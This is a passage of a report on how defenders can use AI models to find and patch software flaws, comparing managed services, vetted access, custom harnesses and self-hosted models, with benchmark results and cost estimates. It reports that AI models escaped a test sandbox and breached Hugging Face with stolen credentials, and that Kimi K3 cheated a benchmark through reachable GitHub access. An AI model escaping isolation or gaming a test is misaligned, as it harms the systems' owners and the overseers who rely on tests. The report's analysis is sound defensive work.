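Team Atlanta won the final with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to stability, as the winner's system kept working throughout while three others stalled or stopped. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams couldn't intervene after deploying their systems, so a failure in one component could halt the whole system. An in-house team can restart a failed run if it notices the failure.

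Microsoft's results also suggest that the harness matters a lot. MDASH's CyberGym score rose from 88.45% in May to 96.5% in June with the same models, which cut the failures from about 174 to 52. Microsoft then tried newer models on those 52 and solved between 19 and 23. Microsoft counted any crash as a success in June but doesn't specify whether it did so in May, so some of the rise may come from a change in scoring. It also doesn't report giving the old models a second try at the 52 failures, so some of the newer models' gains may be luck.

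### A harness on a rented model

MDASH is an elaborate example of this kind of build, with more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. A strong model does the difficult reasoning, smaller ones do most of the checking, and a second strong model makes an independent assessment. If one model flags a possible flaw and another can't refute it, the system treats the finding as more credible. Microsoft's engineers used MDASH to find 16 flaws that the company listed in its May 2026 Windows security release, four of them critical.

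A small team can start from the published competition systems, but these are hard to reuse. Team Atlanta's winning system, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers have since shut down. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that runs such systems on one machine. The framework puts each system in its own containers and limits its processing power, memory and spending on models. All model requests go through a single proxy, so a team can change providers by editing a configuration file.

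Chin and colleagues moved three of ATLANTIS's bug-finding parts to the framework in a little over a week of work, and tested them on eight open-source projects. Each project got 24 hours and a $50 model budget. The system found 10 previously unknown flaws, three of high severity. When the paper was written, maintainers had fixed three of the 10, confirmed another, and not yet responded about the remaining six.

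That is a good result for one computer, but the projects all already had OSS-Fuzz builds and test programs. An organisation with private software would have to create these first. The people who moved ATLANTIS also came from Georgia Tech, home to much of Team Atlanta, so a team new to the code would presumably need longer.

Microsoft reached its May score on CyberGym with generally available models. CyberGym requires only an input that makes a program crash, which is much weaker proof than a full exploit. A team that needs crashes to confirm flaws and test patches may therefore manage without vetted access. But safeguards differ between models, so the team should run a few known flaws through the whole pipeline on its own account before building around a particular model.

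### A self-hosted open-weight model

A team can keep its harness almost unchanged when it switches to a self-hosted model. The proxy in OSS-CRS, for example, can send requests to a model on the team's own machines as easily as to OpenAI or Anthropic.

AISLE, a security firm based in Prague, says its system can run this way, without an internet connection. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, the firm's founder, Fort, says it found 20 of the 23 flaws that the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed over three releases in 2025 and 2026. OpenSSL's public advisories credit the finders, so readers can check the count. But AISLE uses many models, including Anthropic's, and Fort doesn't break the OpenSSL findings down by model. The findings are therefore better evidence for AISLE's harness than for self-hosting.

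#### Did Hugging Face need one?

Hugging Face's response to the July break-in is the clearest documented use of a self-hosted model for defence. Its staff ran agents on GLM-5.2 that rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The agents also extracted traces, such as network addresses, that could reveal the same intruders elsewhere.

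Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reported that safeguards had blocked the work on hosted models. So the responders immediately needed a different model or different permissions, and self-hosting was one of several ways to get them.

Hugging Face doesn't say whether it had applied for vetted access. Approval in advance might have been enough. It could also have run GLM-5.2 on another company's servers, which would have avoided the blocks without any preparation of its own.

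Neither alternative would have kept the log, which contained references to stolen credentials, inside the company. Staff could have removed the references first, but they would have had to search the whole log during an emergency and could have missed some. Hugging Face therefore needed a self-hosted model for confidentiality, and it was also a quick way around the blocks.

Few victims could have done the same during an attack, since hosting AI models is Hugging Face's business. The company gives no error rate for the analysis. Its account shows that GLM-5.2 was useful to experienced responders, who could check its work, but not how it would have compared with the blocked models.

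### A model trained on security data

In August 2026 Microsoft added its own security model to MDASH. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) describes it as a compact model that handles up to 90% of the system's tasks and leaves the hardest to GPT-5.4. The combination scored 96% on CyberGym, about the same as MDASH's earlier score with larger models, at half the cost of Microsoft's previous best setup.

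The 96% score counts any crash, including crashes from flaws that the task wasn't about. The score was 90.4% when at least one of the system's attempts had to trigger the intended flaw, and 86.3% when the system had to choose a single answer. Microsoft's chart compares the 96% with scores of 83.2% to 85.6% for four other models. At 86.3%, the system would lead the best of them by only 0.7 percentage points.

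Microsoft drew on its unusually large record of past exploits and fixes to train the model. Most organisations have no comparable record, but they can use models that other companies have trained. One is Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco made by further training an open-weight Meta model on security text.

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested Foundation-Sec-8B and Anthropic's general model Claude Sonnet 4.6 at securing a network of eight machines. In each round, the model chose security settings for Microsoft Defender, which watches the machines for attacks. The test harness applied the settings, an automated attacker tried to break in, and the model received the results before choosing again. They treat the model comparison as a sample and focus on problems with the testing method, so the paper is little help in choosing between the two models.

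Training one's own model makes the most sense for a narrow task that a team repeats thousands of times, where a small model can replace an expensive one. A general model may do better on varied work, as GPT-5.6-Cyber's weaker results at finding and reporting flaws suggest.

### Whether small models can find what Mythos found

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISLE tested whether much smaller models could recognise the flaws Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, whose code copied data from a network packet into a fixed-size block of memory without checking whether it would fit. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models found this flaw when AISLE gave them the function that contained it. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

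A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability after the fix. AISLE ran the models three times on both versions of the function and published the results. The table shows the results for the six models with complete runs, along with AISLE's grades for them on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the fixed version as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
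|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B- |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

Three of the models called the function vulnerable every time, whether or not it had been fixed. Their verdicts therefore did not show whether this code was safe, even though their explanations of the original flaw were often correct. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six runs, and it had failed a simpler test in which a short program looked vulnerable but was not. Fort concludes that no single model is best at everything and that the system around the models, which is the product AISLE sells, matters more.

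Critics object that AISLE had already done the hard part for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the models received detailed context, including which code to examine and hints about the problem. Fort acknowledges that the tests supplied the function and often a hint, and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone. But Fort argues that a good harness would narrow the search in the same way.

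*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested the objection on the same two flaws. Semgrep gave five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) the whole file containing each flaw, and ran each model eight times per flaw. The models named the right function as their main finding and explained part of the flaw in only 3 of the 80 runs. When Semgrep supplied just the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained at least part of the flaw every time.

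Even the whole-file test was easier than a real search, because Semgrep had picked the right file. A real system, though, would read each file more than once. Qwen 3.6-plus found the flaw in the OpenBSD file once in eight tries. If one in eight were its true success rate, ten readings would find the flaw about 74% of the time. But ten readings of each file in a 1,000-file program would also produce around 10,000 main findings, nearly all of them wrong. A team can handle that many only if its harness rejects false findings automatically, so the proof step is essential for cheap models.

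So the objection is right about what AISLE's test measured, but it doesn't rule out AISLE's approach. Today's best open-weight models are also much stronger than the older ones in the test.

### How much capability is lost outside the vetted programmes

The loss depends on the task, and it seems small for finding flaws and triggering crashes. When Microsoft retried MDASH's 52 failures, GPT-5.5 solved 21 and the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber solved 23. The difference of two could easily be chance, and Microsoft cautions against drawing conclusions from such a small set. GPT-5.5-Cyber solved one of its 23, in an audio program, by exposing a value inside the program and repeatedly changing the input until that value exceeded 128, rather than by working out from the format's rules how to build a hostile audio file.

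Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did poorly at building full exploits when the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested it on ExploitBench. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives its score as 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. That score includes credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 did not get as far as running an attacker's code on any of the 41 tasks. The leading US competitor did so on 20.

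On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Later steps are harder, so the gap in ability is larger than the difference in steps. Kimi K3 was still good at shorter tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that a self-hosted copy solved several problems involving browser exploits and memory errors, and was particularly effective at turning partial access into a complete attack.

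But CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits and attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol answered almost none of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests, so for a defender without vetted access, a weaker model that answers such requests could be more useful for that work.

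Moonshot has since released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and limited its hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3. Its failure rate doubled, but it kept about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3.

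The remaining skill probably comes largely from general coding ability, as Anthropic said of Mythos. If so, removing attack material can't make a strong coding model harmless, and most defenders will hardly notice the loss. The scores are Moonshot's own, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that they come from a launch announcement, not a technical report. They also aren't from the joint UK–US evaluation, so they can't show how much of Kimi K3's gap to the US models remains.

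Unlike the limits in a vetted programme, Moonshot's applies equally to attackers and defenders, and no one can apply to have it lifted. Either could try to restore the lost skills with further training, though whoever modifies the model may take on legal duties.

Open-weight models may also arrive later than defenders expect. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used, because of cybersecurity risk. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links Moonshot's decision to limit the model to similar fears that AI could greatly increase hacking. A team that plans to self-host should keep a tested copy of a model it can already run and treat the next release as a possible upgrade.

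### The build's own risks

#### Untested components

A broken harness can look just like a working one that found nothing. In the DARPA final, ATLANTIS failed silently on every challenge from one Java project while still signalling that it was active. Another finalist lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the component that submitted patches. A company running either system on its own code might have taken an empty report as a sign that the code was safe.

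Prinos and Brush had a similar problem. In early trials, Microsoft Defender's automatic responses locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the test attacker, which left several runs in a row with almost no results. The cause was a build-up of alerts from previous runs, although the results made the network appear secure. Prinos and Brush now clear old alerts after each experiment and run seven checks before the next one, such as whether every machine is reachable and every login still works.

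An in-house team can copy Microsoft's planted-flaw test by keeping a private program with known flaws and running the whole pipeline on it after each change to a model, prompt or tool. If the system normally finds 18 of 20 flaws and then finds none in one run, something has broken. The program should also include safe code that looks dangerous, because otherwise a model that flags all code as flawed would pass.

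A proxy that routes model requests stores the credentials for every provider a team uses, so one flaw in it could expose them all. Five of the seven finalists used the same open-source proxy, LiteLLM. A team should protect its proxy as carefully as a password store.

#### Weak isolation

A system that proves flaws are exploitable has to run dangerous code, and the break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of that kind. Elastic Security Labs identifies the intruders as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which OpenAI was running on ExploitGym with reduced refusals. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a model broke out of its sandbox through an unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI's isolation could fail, a small team shouldn't rely on a single container.

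Poor isolation can also ruin a team's measurements. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, by Paganini, describes a test environment that left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable, which let the model cheat. Frontier Security, which examined the case, recommends blocking all network access by default instead of listing forbidden sites, and checking the commands and network traffic as well as the score.

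In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, systems could reach only approved commercial models and the resources they needed to build software (*ATLANTIS*, 2025). A rented model always requires at least one outside connection, but a self-hosted model can run inside the closed network, so the test environment needs no outside connection once the team has loaded the code.

The code under test can also be malicious. The intruders got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, which ran commands on the machine that processed it. A pipeline that downloads and builds other people's software carries the same risk, because build scripts can run commands too. The team should build in a disposable environment that holds no credentials for other systems, and copy out only the results.

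#### Theft of the tool

A successful build produces a growing list of unpatched flaws, with a working proof for each. This list may be worth more to a thief than the harness, since the competition systems are free to download. Thieves could also target a model trained on the organisation's own incidents, because it might reproduce details of the systems involved.

A team that finds flaws much faster than it can fix them builds up more proofs of unfixed flaws, which an attacker could steal. It can limit the search to what its programmers can repair, and store proofs outside the harness with access only for the people working on a fix. Deleting each proof after the repair would reduce the risk further, but the proof is useful for testing whether a later change brings the flaw back. A sensible compromise is to keep it for testing and restrict access until every affected machine has the patch.

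## What each route costs

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, so the best figure for comparing routes is the cost per flaw fixed:

> cost per flaw fixed = (model use + harness upkeep + triage + patching) ÷ flaws fixed

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use a similar formula. They divide the total cost of generating reports, checking them, and preparing and reviewing fixes by the number of reports that prove genuine. They apply this to a two-week project in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser. They assume the model's work cost between $5,000 and $20,000, or $227 to $909 per flaw. They estimate that checking the reports added $255 to $2,545 per flaw, so people's time may well have cost more than the model.

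Most published figures cover only part of the cost. DARPA put the average cost per task at about $152 when it announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. That figure reflects the models and prices of the time, and it excludes the two years that teams spent building their systems. Chin and colleagues later tested parts of the winning system on a single machine with a total model budget of $400, or at most $40 for each of the ten flaws found and $133 for each of the three that maintainers had fixed when the paper came out.

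A hypothetical example shows how the costs compare. A team runs five scans a month, each using $1,200 of model time, and gets 60 reports, 20 of which describe real flaws. Checking a report takes two hours and fixing a flaw takes eight, at $100 an hour. Maintaining the harness takes another $5,000 of an engineer's time.

| Monthly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Model use | $6,000 |
| Harness upkeep | $5,000 |
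| Triage | $12,000 |
| Patching | $16,000 |
| Total | $39,000 |
| Per flaw fixed | $1,950 |

Halving the model's price would lower the cost per flaw to only $1,800. If the programmers had time for just ten fixes, the cost per flaw would rise to $3,100.

The routes differ mainly in which costs a defender pays directly and which continue when nobody is scanning.

| Route | Model use | Costs that don't depend on the number of scans |
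|---|---|---|
| Managed security service | Included in the firm's fee | Choosing the firm and agreeing on the scope |
| Vetted access | Charged by the token | Security controls, the application and a separate workspace |
| Own harness on a rented model | Charged by the token | Building and maintaining the harness |
| Self-hosted model | Included in the hardware cost | Hardware, the harness and staff to run the model |

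### Current prices

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include its reasoning. The last column of the table gives the price, before any discounts, of an example scan that uses 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Illustrative scan |
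|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 | $100 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | $12.50 | $75 | $775 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $480 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $240 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $120 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $6 |

The Mythos price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the others come from OpenAI's price lists from September to November. In early December, OpenAI's *Compare models* listed the company's most capable general model at $8 and $40, the same prices as Mythos 5.2.

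Restricted models don't always cost more than public ones. According to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, Mythos 5.2 costs the same as the public Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges Daybreak Blue users the ordinary rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as Astra, the model it is based on. Prices can also fall quickly. In April, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 for input and $125 for output, which participants would pay after using up their free credits. Those rates are about three times what Mythos 5.2 costs now.

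Few teams would pay the full $1,200 for the GPT-6 Cyber scan. An agent resends its earlier work to the model at each step, and the model's developer can cache (store) the repeated text and charge less for it. OpenAI charges $25 per million tokens to store GPT-6 Cyber's input for 30 minutes and $2 per million each time the model reads it. If 45 million of the 50 million input tokens were repeats, the scan would cost about $415.

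Teams can also save money on work that isn't urgent, such as a nightly scan. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists half the usual rates for general models when customers submit work as a batch, but GPT-6 Cyber doesn't support batches. Astra's input price doubles for very long inputs, and OpenAI adds 10% when a customer requires it to process data in a particular region.

### Why price per token misleads

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. Anthropic cut the price per token by 20% when it released Fable 5.2 in November. But CloudZero reports that in independent tests at the highest effort setting, each task cost roughly twice as much as with Fable 5.1. The new model must have used about two and a half times as many tokens, or more expensive ones.

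In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar cost gap between two models in OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security. They work for Snyk, which sells a competing scanner. In their tests on 20 web applications with 108 known flaws, Codex Security cost 35 times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol's list prices are only 17 to 20 times as high as Luna's, so Sol apparently used about twice as many tokens.

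Sol cost more but matched fewer flaws, 34 to Luna's 45. However, a match required the scanner to locate the flaw within two lines, and Sol found the right file for 80 of the flaws. Each model also scanned each application only once. The result is therefore weak evidence that Luna is the better scanner, though a programmer given the wrong line number has to spend longer on the report.

The harness can matter even more than the model. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) tested three harnesses with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same ten tasks. In each task, the agent had to find a flaw in a program and write an input that crashed the program.

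| Harness | Tasks solved | Total model cost | Cost per task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

The price per token was the same, but a solved task cost more than 11 times as much in Cybench as in OpenCode. Lu and Chen suggest that Cybench and EnIGMA discard old parts of the conversation too crudely, so the model has to repeat its analysis. Across all their experiments, agents used 60% of their tokens to find and understand code and to work out how to trigger a flaw.

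A lower total bill can also come with poor results. When Lu and Chen added a tool that suggests likely flaws to Cybench, the bill fell to $26.06, but the system solved only two tasks, at $13.03 each. The same tool raised Codex's bill from $21.43 to $24.75 but helped it solve all ten tasks instead of eight, so each solved task cost slightly less.

### When self-hosting breaks even

A self-hosted model has no price per token, but the team pays for the hardware even when no one is using it. A model's size largely determines how much hardware it needs. Some leading open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more, and a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about 1,000 GB. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 GB of fast memory. That would leave only about 128 GB for an agent's long conversations, so a team would probably want two servers.

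Rents vary with the chip and the length of the contract. Two servers with 16 chips between them would cost $58,400 a month to rent, at an assumed $5 an hour per chip. Buying could be cheaper for a team that uses them constantly. If the pair cost an assumed $700,000 and lasted three years, the hardware would come to about $19,000 a month before electricity, space and staff. The buyer would also take the risk that the next good model needs a third server.

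Suppose that a self-hosted system costs $60,000 a month in total. At GPT-6 Cyber's undiscounted price of $1,200 per scan, it breaks even at 50 scans a month. If the self-hosted model finds only 60% as many real flaws per scan, it has to run more scans to reach the same cost per flaw:

> $60,000 ÷ ($1,200 × 0.6) ≈ 83 scans

This example assumes that the servers have enough spare capacity for 83 scans, that the two systems' reports take equally long to check, and that missed flaws cost nothing. The last assumption is the least realistic. If GPT-6 Cyber found ten flaws per scan, it would find 830 in 83 scans, while the self-hosted model would find 498 in the same number. The cost per flaw would be the same, but the self-hosted model would leave 332 more flaws for an attacker to find.

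The result is very sensitive to the inputs.

| Change to the example | Break-even with equal results | Break-even at 60% as many flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 scans | 83 scans |
| Use Mythos 5.2 at $480 per scan | 125 scans | 208 scans |
| Cache GPT-6 Cyber's repeated input, at $415 per scan | 145 scans | 241 scans |

False reports can make it impossible for a self-hosted system to break even. If the self-hosted model produces 20 more false reports per scan and each takes half an hour to reject, again at $100 an hour, every scan costs another $1,000. If the model finds 60% as many flaws as GPT-6 Cyber, each scan replaces only $720 of GPT-6 Cyber's work, so the self-hosted system would cost more per flaw even if the hardware were free.

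Few organisations would run 83 scans of this size every month, so most could justify self-hosting only by the need for confidentiality or independence from a developer. A team that only wants cheap tokens can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten inexpensive models, half of them open-weight, on 95 flaws that AI systems had already found. The models' prices ranged from $0.03 to $1.50 per million input tokens.

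Some self-hosted systems also need much less hardware. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) describes one that runs small models on ordinary graphics chips to rank suspicious code and leaves the rest of the work to conventional software.

### Cheap models against expensive ones

*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a policy memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt from IAPS, warns that relying too much on costly models is like firing multi-million-dollar missiles at cheap drones. It says Mythos costs "roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models". An attacker needs to find only one way in, but a water utility with thousands of devices to watch can't send every alert to the most expensive model.

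The memo doesn't explain the figure of 25. The figure matches the ratio of Mythos Preview's list price to that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model for which Anthropic charged $1 for input and $5 for output. If that is its source, it compares prices per token, not the cost of doing a job. It is also out of date, since Mythos 5.2 costs eight times as much per token as Haiku 4.5 did, though 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna.

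One reply to the memo is that a stronger model may need fewer attempts and produce fewer false reports. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence. Seven models searched 12 parts of Windows for flaws without source code or hints. Each model could write up to 3 million output tokens per part and had to prove each flaw by crashing the system. An automated judge reran the proofs and removed duplicates. The last column of the table below adds an illustrative $200 for checking each report by hand.

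| Model | Flaws found | Share of reports that were new, valid flaws | Model cost per flaw | With $200 of checking per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 84% | $37 | $275 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 86% | $175 | $407 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 60% | $165 | $501 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 19 | 79% | $11 | $264 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15 | 47% | $165 | $592 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 13 | 50% | $386 | $786 |
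| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 57% | $23 | $373 |

The reply holds for some pairs of models. GLM and Sol ran a similar number of experiments, but Sol's caused 431 crashes and GLM's only 76. GLM's total bill was also higher than Sol's, and half of its reports added nothing. DeepSeek is a counterexample because it cost the least per flaw and was nearly as accurate as Sol, but its advantage over Sol almost disappears once the cost of checking is included.

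DeepSeek also found far fewer flaws than Sol, and a bigger budget might not have helped much. It found 10 in the first third of its budget, 7 in the second and 2 in the last, while Sol found 43 in its last third. A team therefore can't use the cost per flaw to estimate how many flaws a model would miss.

A flagship model can exploit more flaws than an open-weight one, but each additional flaw can cost much more. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) ran a flaw-finding system called Gondar with several models on 54 known flaws in Java software. The open-weight GLM-5 exploited 35 of them for $392, or $11.21 each. The most successful flagship model exploited 41 for $3,051, or about $74 each. The six additional flaws therefore cost $2,659 more, or about $443 each. A bank might pay that for a flaw in its payment system, but not for one in a minor internal tool.

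Neither study included Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (Park, 2026), which compiles benchmark results for a Korean developer forum, reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 42.4% for Astra with reduced refusals. GPT-6 Cyber's tokens cost twice as much, so if both models used the same number of tokens, each success would cost about 75% more with GPT-6 Cyber.

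Another test involves attacking known flaws in remote applications. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 94.7% of the time, while Astra refused every task, even with its refusals reduced. A red team that does this kind of work therefore can't save money by choosing Astra, though a team that mostly validates flaws in its own code probably can.

### Sending routine work to cheap models

A harness can use several models and save the expensive one for the hardest steps. In the illustrative scan, sending 90% of the tokens to GPT-6 Luna and the rest to GPT-6 Cyber would cut the cost from $1,200 to about $125. Microsoft's MDASH divides its work in a similar way and halved its cost by using a small security model.

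The safest jobs to give a cheap model are those that software can check. A small model can repair a failed build, convert a report to another format or write starting inputs for a fuzzer. The harness then tests the result and can pass the job to a stronger model if the result doesn't work.

Choosing which code to examine is riskier, because the stronger model never receives what the first step discards. Tal and colleagues tested DeepSec, a scanner that uses simple rules to select files before any model reads them. The rules had dropped every relevant file for 52 of the 108 flaws, so even a perfect model would have missed nearly half. A team can measure this loss by regularly giving the stronger model a random sample of discarded files.

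A cheap first step can also produce too many suspected flaws. *Look Here, Then Decide* cites a test in which models on one consumer graphics chip found the target flaw but reported so many false positives that the results were unusable until the testers added a step to check whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code. The paper also cites a frontier model that found an unknown flaw in an operating system's core, with about 50 false reports for every real one. At half an hour per report and $100 an hour, rejecting those 50 would cost $2,500.

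Some routine work doesn't need a language model. Snyk's conventional scanner checked all 20 applications in 8 minutes and found 89 of the 108 flaws. Claude Opus 5 found 85, and the AI systems in the main comparison took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. Together, the scanner and Opus 5 found 101 flaws. Snyk has an obvious interest in this result, but running a fast conventional scan first takes little time and leaves the model more time for flaws that span several files.

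Routing can also raise costs. Lu and Chen tried four ways to make agents more efficient, some of which used a second model. The methods achieved the same success at a lower total cost in only about a quarter of the comparisons. All four made OpenCode, already the cheapest harness, more expensive without helping it solve more tasks. A team should compare the cost per confirmed flaw before and after adding a model, and remove the model if that cost doesn't fall.

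### The fixed costs of vetted access

Approval also takes staff time. Someone has to gather the evidence, complete the application, set up a separate workspace and rewrite tools that depend on long-lived API keys. The required security controls may mean buying new equipment. OpenAI requires organisations with Daybreak Red to use single sign-on and enforce multi-factor authentication through it.

A large bank probably has most of these controls already. Suppose a smaller company spends 120 hours on the work at $100 an hour, and $1,200 on a managed laptop and security keys for each of ten testers. Its first-year cost is $24,000. At 20 scans a month, that adds $100 to each scan. At one scan a month, it adds $2,000, more than the $1,200 of model use at GPT-6 Cyber's full price. Later years should be cheaper, although rule changes such as Anthropic's December ban on API keys bring new work.

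OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Blue also makes financial sense because it loosens the safeguards on cheaper general models and avoids Red's stricter requirements. A team can then record which jobs the model still refuses and decide whether those jobs justify the cost of Red.

A security firm can spread the fixed costs over its customers. If it spent the same $24,000 and had 50 customers, each customer's share would be $480. The fee also has to cover the firm's testers, harness and profit, so a managed service won't always be cheaper. A buyer can compare a quote with the other routes by adding the cost of its own patching and dividing the total by the number of flaws it expects to fix.

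## Skills, and organisations that lack them

Defenders have to do some of the work themselves, whichever route they take. For example, a hospital can hire a security firm whose staff know how to run a frontier model, but only the hospital can decide when it may restart a server.

### The jobs that remain

| Job | Managed service | Vetted access with the developer's tools | Own harness on a rented model | Self-hosted model |
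|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and giving permission | Defender, with the firm's advice | Defender | Defender | Defender |
| Operating the model | Firm | Defender | Defender | Defender |
| Triage | Mostly the firm | Defender | Defender | Defender |
| Writing the fix | Whoever maintains the software | Same | Same | Same |
| Testing and installing the fix | Defender | Defender | Defender | Defender |
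| Building the harness | Firm | Developer | Defender | Defender |
| Machine-learning engineering (choosing, adapting and evaluating models) | Firm | Mostly the developer | Defender | Defender |
| Hosting the model | Firm or developer | Developer | Developer or cloud provider | Defender |

An organisation can do without machine-learning engineers by renting a model and using its developer's scanner. Triage is harder to avoid, because someone has to judge every report.

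Even the companies that make the models are short of people who can do this. Anthropic works with outside security research firms, yet by October 2026 it had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 suspected flaws that Claude had found in open-source software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the backlog to a shortage of human reviewers.

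Programmers who can write the fixes are scarce too. OpenAI's June announcement, *Daybreak* (2026), cites Linux Foundation and Harvard research on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of those projects, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year.

Hospitals and utilities compete with banks for security staff, and banks can pay more. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, warn that training skilled people could take years even if these organisations raised pay.

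### Is finding flaws still the bottleneck?

OpenAI argued in its June announcement that defenders' bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them. The largest relevant counts come from Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in October that the project had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated critical or high, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners.

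Since the larger figure relies on a survey, each partner presumably applied its own standard for what counts as verified. For Anthropic's open-source scanning, the company's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. A true positive is a candidate that an outside research firm reviewed and confirmed as real, even if it was a duplicate or the maintainer won't fix it. The true positive rate this autumn was between 91% and 94%, which gives roughly 5,500 true positives among the 6,000 reviewed candidates. The "verified" open-source flaws are therefore probably the ones that reviewers confirmed. Some of them may have been known already, and others may never get a fix.

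Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of its open-source findings. The table gives the ledger's figures for 2 November, as reported in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Open-source findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 37,966 |
| Made public | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

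VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, points out that the total grew by nearly 12,000 in two months while the number of fixes grew by 15, and calls the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick, a German website about AI, accepts part of this criticism in *Glasswing* (2026) but thinks another part rests on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers.

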